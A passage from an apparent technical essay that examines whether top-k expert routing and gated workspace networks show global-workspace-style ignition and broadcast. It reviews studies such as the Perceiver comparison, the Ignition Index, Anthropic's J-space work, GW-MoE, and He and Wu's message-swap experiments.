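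Global workspace theory leaves some room for a defender to argue that admission is all there is to ignition. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) points out that the theory has no clearly stated necessary and sufficient conditions for consciousness, and no formal method for deciding whether an arbitrary system has a workspace. Albantakis also objects to adding requirements just to exclude systems that seem too simple to be conscious.

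Requiring persistence is not a manoeuvre of this kind, because self-sustaining activity was part of the neuronal theory long before anyone compared it with routers, and it explains why brief stimuli can have lasting effects. But Albantakis's discussion also contains a warning for the other side, an argument by Doerig and colleagues that two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace would already meet the theory's functional criteria. The self-exciting unit is even simpler. It ignites but has no specialised modules and nowhere to broadcast, so ignition alone can't make something a global workspace.

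Functionalism, the view that what matters is what a system does rather than what it is made of, doesn't support the original argument either. Albantakis notes that on a purely functional view, even a giant lookup table, which stores an output for every possible input, might implement a workspace. But to match the self-exciting unit, the table would have to give different outputs for the same current input, depending on what came before. A top-k gate always gives the same output for the same scores, so it differs from the self-exciting unit in what it does.

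### The Perceiver study

Some researchers have used "ignition" even more broadly than the argument does. In *The Perceiver Architecture is a Functional Global Workspace*, Juliani, Kanai and Sasai (2022) studied a network that uses attention to read from modules into a small workspace, processes the contents there, and uses attention again to send the results back. They treat the reading as ignition and the sending back as broadcasting. The Perceiver uses ordinary softmax attention, so on this view ignition doesn't even require a hard cut-off.

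They required a workspace to handle a changing set of modules, select among them, maintain information, and manipulate it. They compared the complete Perceiver with three reduced versions. One lacked self-attention, through which the parts of the workspace exchange information. Another replaced cross-attention, which connects the workspace to the modules, with ordinary feed-forward networks. The third lacked both kinds of attention.

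The networks received sequences of images, with each quarter of an image serving as a visual module. In the simplest task, Digit-ID, they had to name the digit shown. In N-Back, they had to name the digit from two steps earlier. Each of these tasks had one variant in which the digit moved to a different quarter during testing, and another in which a paler distractor digit appeared. In Cue-Recall, the network first saw an instruction to find a sum, minimum or maximum, then marks in up to four quarters, and then a digit in each quarter. It had to apply the operation to the digits in the marked quarters.

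| Task | Complete Perceiver | No self-attention | No cross-attention | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit-ID | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Digit-ID, digit moved | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Digit-ID, distractor | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| N-Back | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| N-Back, digit moved | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| N-Back, distractor | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Cue-Recall | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

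The clearest result is that cross-attention lets a network find a digit in a new place. In the distractor tasks, which test selection most directly, the complete Perceiver did best on the N-Back version but had the lowest score on the Digit-ID version.

Cue-Recall was supposed to test all four criteria at once. According to the study's text, the complete Perceiver significantly outperformed the other networks, none of which did better than chance. But the study's table gives the complete Perceiver and the version without self-attention the same score, 0.56. Unless that entry is a mistake, the task provides no evidence that self-attention is necessary.

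The plain N-Back task is the most informative for the comparison with ignition. A network can solve it only by remembering a digit after the image has gone. All four versions scored at least 0.87, and the version without attention scored 0.94. Its memory came from the workspace state it carried from step to step, so the networks did not need attention-based selection to hold content.

Juliani and colleagues didn't vary the strength of a digit in any of the tasks to look for a threshold, or check whether responses near one fell into two groups. They leave the network's internal dynamics to future work. Their results support the claim that the Perceiver can perform some of a workspace's functions, but they don't show that it ignites, unless ignition is defined to include reading through attention.

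### Ignition as what follows admission

VanRullen and Kanai separate the two processes that the argument treats as one. In their proposed workspace, attention determines which modules are connected. The workspace sends out a query that reflects the current task, and a module connects if its key matches. An especially strong or surprising input has a "master key" that gives it access regardless of the query. This stage resembles choosing which modules write to a shared workspace, and a top-k rule could carry it out.

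VanRullen and Kanai tentatively place ignition after a module has been connected to the workspace. The workspace copies the module's content and translates it into a form suited to each of the other modules. For instance, the sight of a tiger would produce a representation of the word "tiger" and another of a plan to run away. These translations return to the shared space and may change what it holds, which leads to new translations, and so on. They suggest that ignition might be this long-lasting exchange between the modules' representations, and they think a pathway from the workspace back to the modules may be essential to it.

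On this account, winning a top-k selection would only grant access, while ignition would be the sustained exchange that can follow. This is a proposal, not a finding, but it gives a clear way to compare the two kinds of network. In an expert layer, each chosen expert processes the token once and adds its output to the residual stream. It doesn't receive a response and revise its output, and the next layer has different experts. A recurrent shared-workspace network has the necessary loop, because modules write to the slots, read from them, and form their next queries from states that the slots have changed. Whether a content circulates in this loop and sustains itself depends on what the network has learned.

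### Could gated slots learn to ignite?

The gates of a shared workspace make such learning possible, because they depend partly on what the slot already holds.

The forget gate sets how much of a slot's old content stays. It is always below 1, so it can't sustain the content by itself. At 0.90, a slot loses half its content in about seven steps, and at 0.99, in about 69. To hold its content indefinitely, the slot has to write it back to itself, which it can do because the old content is among the candidates for the new proposal.

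Suppose a slot holds a single number m and gives all its attention to its own old content, which the learned matrices double. Let both gates equal σ(4 tanh(m) − 3), where −3 stands for all other influences on the gates. The input gate multiplies the tanh of the proposal, 2m, and the forget gate multiplies the old content, m, so the slot follows

m → σ(4 tanh(m) − 3) × (tanh(2m) + m).

A slot that starts at 0.8 fades to zero, while one that starts at 1.2 climbs to about 2.6 and stays there. The threshold is just below 1. Larger content opens the gates wider, which preserves more of it, so the slot shows amplification and persistence as well as a threshold. These hand-picked values show that the equations allow ignition, but not that training would produce it. A fixed top-k rule also makes ignition harder, because k modules send new material at every step and training must make the slot filter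 it out.

Research on other recurrent networks suggests that training can produce such switches, but that trained networks often remember in other ways. *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory* (2020) used cells that can move between having one stable state and two. In a trained network with four layers of 100 cells, the share of cells with two stable states tended to rise in the second and third layers when the network received an input it had to remember. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) found that networks learn much better if they are first prepared so that their inputs can bring them to many stable states.

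Gates can also hold information in a graded way. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) examined trained networks and found that the gated ones relied mostly on marginally stable states. Such a state neither pulls nearby values back nor pushes them away, so the network can keep a value of 0.4 as easily as one of 0.9. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) found that gating let a memory network settle anywhere in a continuous range of states, depending on where it started. Such a slot would retain its content well, but weak content would stay weak instead of fading or igniting.

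Goyal and colleagues reset the slots of a shared workspace at every layer and showed that letting slots persist across layers speeds up learning. However, their experiment compared learning curves, which can't show whether a trained workspace's slots have a threshold or two stable states.

*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) comes closer to a measurement. Phua trained simulated agents to move through a small grid world, remember two cues and report them later. The cues could reach the agents' decisions only through a workspace of four slots. The agents reported both cues correctly in 99.5 per cent of episodes with all four slots, 28.1 per cent with two slots and none without a workspace.

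Phua also measured "ignition sharpness", the steepest rise in the workspace's total activity. It was about 0.15 with four slots, 0.06 with two and zero with none. But items don't compete for access to this workspace. Each new item goes into the first empty slot, or overwrites a predetermined slot if none is empty. Writing a vector into an empty slot suddenly raises total activity even without self-amplification, so a sharp rise is weak evidence of ignition.

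The same problem affects the evidence for persistence. Phua presented distracting stimuli after a cue, using either four slots or two. The cue's signal initially jumped to about 0.78 with either number of slots. It lasted through four distractors when there were four slots, but had turned negative by the second distractor when there were only two. How long the signal lasted depended on when new material overwrote it, as in any buffer of limited size. Ignited content would instead resist replacement for a time.

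A further test removed the workspace a quarter at a time. A decoder could read the stimulus from the agents' internal state about equally well at every capacity from 25 to 100 per cent, but not at zero capacity. Phua calls this discontinuity "ignition-analogous" in a loose sense and does not claim a precise threshold. The discontinuity occurs as the size of the workspace changes, whereas ignition occurs when the strength of a content crosses a threshold. Phua also states that the design tests limited capacity and broadcast rather than competition for access. Whether competing modules can ignite a gated slot therefore remains open.

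### What a steepness score can measure

A single number for how suddenly a network changes state would make such questions easier to settle. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, proposes one for language models. The method trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the residual stream at each layer to find out how well that layer represents a piece of information, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the probe's accuracy:

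accuracy at layer ℓ = low + (high − low) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀))).

Here ℓ₀ is the midpoint of the transition, and its steepness, β, is the index. The information becomes readable within a few layers when β is large and builds up gradually when β is small.

Such a score can't establish that a top-k gate ignites. Plotting a top-1 candidate's weight against its score gives a perfect step by construction, so the best-fitting β is infinite for both a trained router and one with random parameters. Plotting the self-exciting unit's final activity against its input also gives a step, so the two curves can look the same even though only the unit amplifies and retains its input. Steepness describes the shape of a response at one moment, while ignition and top-k selection differ mainly in what happens over time.

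The index handles steps poorly even in the networks that Rahbar tested. The method capped β at 300 when the best fit was close to a step, which happened in 116 of 504 fits (23 per cent). Many of these fits came from heavily masked text, on which the probes did little better than chance and the fitted curve meant little.

Rahbar tested twelve models from five families. GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 are ordinary transformers, Huginn is a transformer that runs the same block repeatedly, and Mamba doesn't use attention. None of them has expert routing or shared slots, so the results aren't direct evidence about either kind of top-k network.

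The ordinary transformers had an average β of 130.0, compared with 111.0 for Huginn and 68.7 for Mamba. Rahbar takes the gap between the transformers and Mamba as a sign that attention acts as a global broadcast. Training the probes on shuffled labels reduced the average from 113.1 to 11.8, which is good evidence that the index responds to real information in the models.

However, the sizes of the averages are hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, most of a transition takes 4.39/β layers. Averages of 130 and 69 would both mean that the change takes less than a tenth of a layer, but Rahbar describes the larger Mamba model's accuracy as rising almost in a straight line. A minority of extreme fits probably dominates the averages. Leaving out the capped fits lowers them to 77.2 for the transformers and 36.4 for Mamba. The gap remains, but the averages still can't be interpreted as the formula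 intends.

The index also follows a fixed input through the layers, whereas experiments on people vary the strength of the stimulus, which is the variable that matters most for ignition. Rahbar separately varied the strength of the input by masking some of the words, and predicted that stronger inputs would produce steeper transitions. The prediction failed, and several models had their steepest transitions with weak or intermediate inputs.

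The result for Huginn is more suggestive because this model contains a loop. Its β, measured across repetitions of its block rather than across depth, rose from 111.0 to 234.8. So information appeared more abruptly as the loop ran, as it would if feedback amplified it. But a loop can also compute an answer suddenly without any feedback that would sustain it, and the measurement did not test whether the answer survived once the input was removed. Rahbar therefore describes the index as measuring structural analogues of ignition, not ignition over time.

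## Does routing to experts broadcast anything?

A system could select content without broadcasting it. In global workspace theory, the winning content also has to reach the other modules, which is why VanRullen and Kanai treat access to the workspace as only the start of the process. Expert layers clearly select, but whether they also broadcast depends on what counts as broadcast.

### Three conditions

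In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long describe the traditional idea of broadcast, in which all modules receive the same information from the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache add that any processor can read this information and act on it. Broadcast therefore has three conditions: the content must be the same for all modules, available to all of them, and in a form they can use.

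Suppose a person sees a river rising. If the speech system receives information about the river while the motor system receives only the colour of the sky, the two have no common content to act on together. If the information about the river reaches only memory, it is an ordinary message between two modules. If it reaches the speech system only as a pattern of edges and colours, the person still can't say "flood".

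In a shared-workspace network, every module has access to the same slots but mixes them in its own proportions. An expert layer works quite differently.

### Who receives a token

Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token of a sentence to two of them, while a workspace with four modules selects one word of that sentence.

| Token | Experts that receive it | Workspace modules that receive it |
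|---|---|---|
| The | 1 and 4 | none |
| river | 2 and 3 | none |
| flooded | 1 and 3 | all four |
| the | 1 and 4 | none |
| bank | 2 and 3 | none |

With five tokens and k = 2, the router makes ten deliveries, two for each token, while a workspace with four processors makes four deliveries, all of the same word. In general, the router makes T × k deliveries for T tokens, and the workspace makes one to each of its n processors.

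A larger k doesn't turn routing into broadcast. In a layer with four experts, setting k = 4 would send every token to every expert, but the layer would no longer select anything. Raising k therefore makes a layer less selective as each token reaches more experts. A workspace can be selective and still broadcast widely because it selects among contents, not recipients. In Kimi K3, 880 of the 896 routed experts in a layer don't receive a given token. The shared experts receive all tokens, without any selection.

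The losing experts don't receive the result afterwards either. In a standard transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones. The output that expert 7 in layer 20 adds at "bank" can therefore reach layer 21, but it can't reach the other experts in layer 20 directly, even when they process a later word. It can reach them only if it affects a word that the model generates and then processes as input.

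Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*. They accept that mixture-of-experts models have specialised parts, which is half of what the theory requires. But the experts share a single representational space, and a router selects them token by token. The models therefore have no limited workspace that admits one content, and they don't send any such content back to modules with their own representations.

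The experts' shared representational space is a weaker reason to deny that routing is broadcast than the token-by-token selection is. It counts against treating experts as separate modules, but it also makes information easier to use, since nothing has to be translated. The objection doesn't depend on the shared space, because even if the experts were as separate as vision and speech, most of them would not receive a given token.

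### The residual-stream reply

A defender of expert layers could argue that the residual stream broadcasts what the experts write. For example, if an expert identifies "bank" as a riverbank, it adds this information to the stream, where every later layer can read it, and attention can carry it to every later word. On this view, the router selects which experts write to the stream, much as a shared-workspace network lets a few modules write to slots that all of them read.

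This reply is largely right that later components read the same vector and that training has fitted them to a common format. But earlier layers can't read the new information, and in later expert layers only the shared experts and the ones the router chooses process it. A later router still scores all its experts using the full vector, so the information can influence which of them run.

The difficulty is that the residual stream holds the original token vector, the output of every attention head and the output of every chosen expert. Being in the stream therefore gives a content no advantage over its rivals, which are there too.

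The router also doesn't keep rival contents out, because it chooses experts before they run, and the unchosen ones never produce an output to reject. In a workspace, modules have already computed the contents that lose, such as the image from one eye while the person is aware of the image from the other.

An ordinary transformer, with one feed-forward network per layer and no router, has the same kind of stream, so any broadcasting the stream does doesn't require routing. The reply shows that transformers share information widely, but it doesn't show that winning a top-k selection makes a content widely available.

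The defender can still look for the limit in the components that read the stream. Each component multiplies the stream by its own learned matrix, so it responds strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Perhaps many components respond to the same small set of directions. Content stored there would be available almost everywhere, while other content would stay local even though it sits in the same vector. Researchers at Anthropic have found something like this.

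### Directions the model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Claude for information that the model is ready to talk about. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, takes its name from the Jacobian, a table that records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For layer ℓ, they computed

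J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t),

where h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at position t and h_final(t′) is the final vector at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts.

Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A stream that points strongly in the "spider" direction contains something that, across many contexts, would make the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. The averaging separates this general tendency from the particular word the model is about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for everything that can be expressed by combining a few of these directions, usually at most 25.

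Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the text nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the matching answer in 70 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

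To test broadcast more directly, they asked whether many operations use the same vector. They swapped "France" for "China" in sentences about the country's capital, language and continent, and did the same with animals, months and numbers. Of 192 swaps, 76 produced the appropriate new answer, and 101 did at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that had been only weakly present before the swap. The results suggest that several operations can use the same vector, although even the stronger swap worked only about half the time.

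J-space also seems to matter more than its size would suggest. Gurnee and colleagues split Claude's representation of each concept into a part inside J-space, which typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They asked Claude to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space part for another item's put the new item among Claude's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from influencing J-space, swapping it had no effect.

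Other abilities don't depend on J-space. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-space. When asked, Claude named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so some information about the language guides the writing by another route.

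### How much fits, and how widely it spreads

About 25 of the directions are active at once in the middle layers, beyond what chance would produce, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the stream. These 25 directions need not represent 25 separate ideas, since the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean" after the single word "shark".

Lists of words gave a better measure of how much J-space can hold. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in J-space at any time across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When all 80 words belonged to the same category, nearly the whole category was present after the first few, including words Claude had not yet read. If the list then switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words. J-space therefore behaves as if it had limited room, unlike the residual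 stream as a whole, and new topics displace old ones.

Gurnee and colleagues tested how widely the contents of J-space spread by measuring how strongly the next feed-forward block responds to a direction. The typical response to a random direction is 1 by definition. The response to J-space directions rose to about 10 in the middle layers, while the response to the output directions of individual neurons stayed near 1. This measures the strength of the response rather than the number of recipients, but a separate analysis found that J-space directions also connect to more neurons.

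Attention carries the information between words. Each layer has several attention heads, which each perform their own attention computation. The researchers identified the 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers that copied J-space directions most strongly and faithfully. At the most affected layers, switching these heads off left 67 per cent of the top 25 J-space words in place, compared with 86 per cent for randomly chosen heads. The next-word prediction changed at just 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads. But when the researchers planted a concept in J-space and asked Claude to report it, switching off the identified heads reduced its success rate from 54 to 9 per cent.

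In this part of the stream, many components can use the same content, but it doesn't reach every component. The middle layers can't send it back to the first third of the network, where the lens finds almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues also don't claim that the rest of the model consists of separate modules, so "all modules" has no precise meaning here.

### Does J-space ignite?

The researchers also looked for an all-or-none switch. In sentences such as one about a sister who has always wanted to visit a certain country, they replaced the country's input vector with a blend of two:

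(1 − α)e_B + αe_A.

Here e_A and e_B are the vectors for the two countries, and α rises from 0 to 1. The experiment covered 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. As α rose, the representation in the early layers changed smoothly. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, the representation stayed close to one country and then switched sharply to the other. For evenly balanced blends, the responses to different sentences fell into two groups, especially within J-space.

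This resembles the split that Sergent and colleagues found in listeners, but the weights of the two countries always add up to one. The experiment therefore varies only their relative strength, and a plain top-1 choice between them would also switch sharply. Researchers would have to present one country alone at increasing strengths to find an absolute threshold, and withdraw the input to learn whether the winner sustains itself. So far, the result is good evidence for exclusive competition, but both ignition and top-1 selection involve such competition, so the result can't be used to distinguish them.

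Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the competition for J-space resembles ignition in the brain. They also list several weaknesses of the lens. It can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can show "spider" and "legs" but not how they relate. It also finds almost no J-space content in the early layers, either because there is little to find or because the lens fails there.

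The study does not establish what causes a representation to enter J-space, which is its most important gap for the residual-stream reply. Numbers appeared in J-space when Claude was asked for the length of a line of text, but not when it only had to continue the text with suitable line breaks, although it still used the length. Something therefore selects content according to the task, but the study examined representations and did not test whether a router does the selecting.

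A replication suggests that a small, widely read set of representations can form in a network without a router. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports in the *External commentary* that the study's core claims also hold for Qwen 3.6 27B. This model probably has no expert layers, and therefore no top-k routing among experts, because the names of Qwen's mixture-of-experts models usually include a second figure for the parameters in use, as in Qwen3-235B-A22B.

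### Is it a workspace?

Dehaene and Naccache think that J-space meets one of their two criteria for conscious processing in a machine, global availability, and shows early signs of the other, self-monitoring. Besides their reservations about ignition, they worried that 25 active concepts would far exceed the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. The list experiments eased this worry, and Dehaene and Naccache suggest that J-space may hold a single "state of mind" with many facets.

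Their other reservation is that a transformer has no loops within a single pass, whereas recurrent activity sustains the brain's workspace. Two things partly substitute for loops, they note: successive layers can carry out successive steps, and a model generating text takes its own output as input. They also propose testing whether J-space helps the model bridge a gap between two related items, as conscious access seems to do in some learning experiments. In the version for Claude, a word such as "violin" at the start of a sequence determines the last word, with distracting words in between. In preliminary results, removing J-space content harms performance when the gap is long but not when the two words are adjacent.

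Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long are more cautious. They distinguish three claims of increasing strength. The first is that a model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with common mechanisms that govern what enters and what effects it has. The third is that this stream is a workspace in the full sense, which connects separate modules and sends them all the same information. They find the evidence for the first claim strong, but they aren't yet convinced of the second, let alone the third.

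They give a simple alternative explanation for the wide influence of J-space. The lens picks out directions that affect future words, so we should expect those directions to have large effects inside the model. Each direction might produce its effects through a different mechanism. Similarly, the attention heads that copy J-space well on average might each copy only fragments of it. The switch between countries and the displacement of old topics are evidence of common mechanisms, but don't show what those mechanisms are.

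The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* goes further and argues that J-space is little more than a measure of how easily a model can report something. On this view, "broadcast" means only that later layers tend to use highly reportable information, and "ignition" means only that a model commits to one reading of an ambiguous input. The logit lens, an older and simpler tool that applies the model's output matrix directly to a middle layer, also reveals much of the same structure.

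This is a fair objection to inferring consciousness from the results, but it doesn't explain all of them. A measure of reportability could have missed the vectors that a model uses to count a spider's legs. The definition of the lens also doesn't imply that the line-length information should stay out of J-space in one task and enter it in another.

The essay's other objection concerns the sharp division into early, middle and late layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another researcher's early analysis of open models did not find such a sharp division. The essay's author treats that analysis as provisional, but Gurnee and colleagues also note that the division is more gradual in some models and that their sampling of layers exaggerated its sharpness.

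In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, Tait argues that J-space is working memory, which keeps information available while the layers process it, rather than a workspace. In Tait's view, a workspace needs parallel units that compete to submit content, and it has to send the winning content back to them for another round. A standard transformer only passes information forward.

The dispute with Tait is mostly about whether "all modules" has to include the ones that produced the content. If it does, J-space doesn't qualify as broadcast, because the layers that built a representation can't receive it again within the same pass. If availability to many later components is enough, J-space comes close to broadcast. On either reading, top-k routing is not responsible for any broadcast J-space achieves.

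### Sending uncertain tokens to every expert

One method, *GW-MoE*, does send some tokens to all the experts in a layer. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) took the idea from global workspace theory because a mixture of experts, they write, "has no component similar to the global workspace". They apply the method only during fine-tuning, when a trained model learns a further task from additional examples.

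The rule depends on how evenly the router spreads its weights. If g₁ to gₙ are the softmax weights of all n experts, the entropy is

H = −(g₁ ln g₁ + … + gₙ ln gₙ).

The entropy of the expert weights, H, is zero when one expert has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n experts have equal weight. If H is below a threshold, the layer uses the top k experts as usual. If H reaches the threshold, every expert processes the token, and the layer takes the weighted sum of their outputs. About 5 per cent of entropies in the original model reach this threshold. Another setting caps the number of tokens in each batch that can go to all experts.

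The earlier candidates A to D, with scores of 2.0, 1.9, 0.5 and −1.0, have an entropy of about 1.04, or 75 per cent of the maximum. Dividing the scores by 100 raises the entropy to almost 100 per cent of the maximum. Top-2 would pick A and B in both cases, but *GW-MoE* could treat the second as too uncertain and send the token to all four.

Wu and colleagues argue that the router often chooses experts badly for tokens whose routing is uncertain. In the last layer of JetMoE-8B, a model with eight experts, picking experts at random for these tokens gave better average results than using the router's choices. Doing the same for an equal share of arbitrary tokens made results worse. If every expert learns to handle the uncertain tokens during fine-tuning, it matters less which one the router picks afterward.

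The first test of the method used Switch-Base-8, which has eight experts and uses one per token. The figures below are averages of three runs. The last column gives results when the model also sent uncertain tokens to all experts during inference.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | *GW-MoE* | *GW-MoE*, all experts at inference too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (GLUE) | 83.32 | 83.85 | 83.70 |
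| Questions about Wikipedia texts (SQuAD) | 83.35 | 83.52 | 83.48 |
| Questions about references in a text (Quoref) | 25.97 | 26.56 | 26.43 |
| Summaries of dialogues (DialogSum) | 24.06 | 24.34 | 24.26 |

The gains are small but consistent. On JetMoE-8B, the method raised the score on school mathematics from 26.1 to 27.2 and on programming from 30.5 to 32.3. The method slowed the fine-tuning of Switch-Base-8 by roughly 10 per cent. Using all the experts at inference didn't help on any of the four tests in the table and lowered the scores slightly.

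Another test supports the explanation that the experts had learned the same things. When Wu and colleagues made Switch-Base-8 choose experts at random for uncertain tokens, its SQuAD score fell by 3.07 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 0.78 after fine-tuning with *GW-MoE*. The router did not become more certain. In JetMoE-8B, fine-tuning with either method roughly tripled the number of uncertain tokens.

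During fine-tuning, *GW-MoE* meets the conditions for broadcast within a layer, since all the experts receive the same token in a format they already use. The cap also limits how many uncertain tokens can be broadcast. But the rule selects tokens because their routing is uncertain, not because they matter to the task. In JetMoE-8B, the tokens selected most often were words such as "to", "in" and "of". After fine-tuning, the layer goes back to sending each token to a few experts. Several experts keep copies of the same knowledge, but no current content is available to all of them.

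### Broadcast after a tournament

The Conscious Turing Machine separates selection from broadcast more cleanly. The computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum designed it as a formal model of Baars's theory. It has a very large number of processors and a short-term memory that holds one item, called a chunk. At each step, every processor submits a chunk with a weight for its importance. A tournament picks one winner, which enters the short-term memory and then goes to all the processors.

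In the basic probabilistic version, chunks meet in pairs, and the chance that a chunk advances is proportional to its value. The winner of each match carries the combined value of both chunks into the next round. Suppose the four modules of the drifting car submit chunks with values of 5 for the lane, 3 for the sound, 1 for the pedestrian and 1 for the radio. The lane beats the sound with a probability of 5/8 and then enters the final with a value of 8, against 2 for the other side. Its overall chance is

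5/8 × 8/10 = 1/2.

This is its share of the total value, 5 out of 10. If the lane met the pedestrian first, its chance would be 5/6 × 6/10, which is again one half. The arrangement of the tournament therefore doesn't affect a chunk's chance of winning, and a weak chunk can occasionally win.

If the chunk with the higher value always advanced unchanged, the tournament would be a top-1 choice. In the random version, if each value is exp(s), where s is the chunk's score, each chunk wins with a probability equal to its softmax weight. In the earlier example, A would win 46 per cent of the time and B 42 per cent, but only the winner would enter the memory, without being blended with the others.

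The winning chunk meets all three conditions for broadcast. Every processor receives the same chunk, and its content is in a common internal language that the Blums call Brainish. But the competition involves no ignition. A chunk doesn't have to pass a fixed threshold, and other processors don't send it supporting feedback while it competes. After winning, it doesn't hold its place by exciting itself, because the next winner replaces it. Processors can respond to a broadcast by submitting related chunks, so a topic may last for many steps, but this depends on what they submit rather than on how the winner is selected.

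The machine shows that simply choosing one winner is enough for selection, provided that something else delivers the winner to every part of the machine. An expert layer could, in principle, do the same by comparing tokens and sending the best one to all its experts. In Kimi K3, sending one token to all 896 routed experts would take as many expert runs as sending 56 tokens to 16 experts each. The layer could therefore broadcast one token in every 56 without extra expert runs, but the other 55 would get no routed expert.

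## Testing what selection and broadcast do in trained networks

A workspace can deliver content to every module without any module using it, so a network's design doesn't settle whether its broadcast does anything. Researchers usually test this by measuring how well the network does its task and by ablation, which means switching the broadcast channel off to see whether performance drops. He and Wu argue that these checks show only that the channel carries information the network needs, not what the modules do with it.

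He and Wu give the example of a network that has to answer the question "Where is the football?". The holder module stores who has each object, and the location module stores where each person is and gives the answer. Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room. The holder module might send "Jeff", and the location module would then look up Jeff in its own records and find "room". They call this recombination, the kind of use that global workspace theory describes. But the message might already contain the answer "room", which the location module would only pass on. They call this relay. In both cases, the network answers correctly when the channel is on and fails when it is off.

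### A message from another input

To tell recombination from relay, He and Wu swap in a message from another input. The original input puts Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The other input puts Bill in the kitchen with the football. They run the network on the original input but replace the holder module's message with the one it wrote for the other input. The answer then depends on what the location module does with the message:

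| Answer | What the location module did |
|---|---|
| Room | Ignored the message |
| Kitchen | Relayed an answer that the message already contained |
| Hospital | Took Bill's name from the message and looked Bill up in its own records |

"Hospital" is the hybrid answer because it combines a fact from each input. It is wrong for both inputs, so a network is very unlikely to give it without combining them.

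Researchers often make such swaps with an input that differs only in who has the football. Bill would then be in the hospital in both inputs, so relay and recombination would give the same answer. He and Wu demonstrated the problem with two models that differed only in their training data. The usual swap changed the answer in all 512 cases in both models, so they looked the same. With three possible answers, one model gave the relayed answer and the other gave the hybrid answer, each in all 512 cases.

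They also checked the method on four small networks whose design fixed where the computation took place. It correctly identified relay or recombination in all 4,096 cases.

### A model with only one channel

He and Wu's main model, AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), is a language model with 6.9 million parameters. Each input describes a small world of four objects, four people and four places. The model has four recurrent modules. The holder module receives only the sentences about who has what, and the location module receives only those about who is where. The other two receive none of the sentences and only compete for the workspace.

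The model takes four rounds to produce each token of its answer. In each round, the two modules with records look something up, every module updates its state and writes a message p, and the workspace forms a weighted mixture of the messages:

b = π₁p₁ + π₂p₂ + π₃p₃ + π₄p₄.

The weights π come from a softmax over the four modules and an empty option that contributes nothing. The competition is therefore soft, unlike a top-k choice. All the modules receive the same mixture, which helps determine what they look up in the next round. The output has no direct access to the workspace, so a broadcast can affect the answer only through the module that produces the answer.

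He and Wu trained four such models, giving them feedback only on their final answers. On new worlds, the models correctly answered 2,006 of 2,048 questions that required both kinds of record, or 98 per cent. He and Wu then examined whether the models needed the workspace, what they did with a message, how the message took effect, and whether one message could serve several modules.

Switching off the workspace lowered the models' accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on questions that needed both kinds of record, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed only one. Without the workspace, the models correctly answered 21 to 27 per cent of the questions that needed both, whereas an ideal guesser with only the answering module's records would have reached 46 to 53 per cent. The models had therefore come to depend on the workspace more than their design required.

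When He and Wu swapped in a message, the models gave the hybrid answer in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent without the swap. After the swap, the models relayed the other input's answer in 1 per cent of cases and kept their original answer in 0.7 per cent.

The sending module in these models can't read the records it would need to work out the whole answer, so this result is less surprising than it looks. A variant in which the sending module reads both kinds of record is more convincing, because the models still gave the hybrid answer in 97 per cent of cases even though relay was now easy. He and Wu did get other models to relay by making the answering module's records unreliable during training. Scrambling these records in a quarter of the relevant examples was enough to make four models relay in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. Which module worked out the answer therefore depended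 on the training data as well as the wiring.

He and Wu tested how the message took effect by intervening on the answering module's query, the vector it uses to search its records. When they left the swapped message in place but restored the original query, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original message but inserted the query that the swapped message had caused, the answer matched that of the full swap in 2,047 cases. The broadcast therefore works by changing what the answering module looks up. In the example, it makes the location module search for Bill instead of Jeff.

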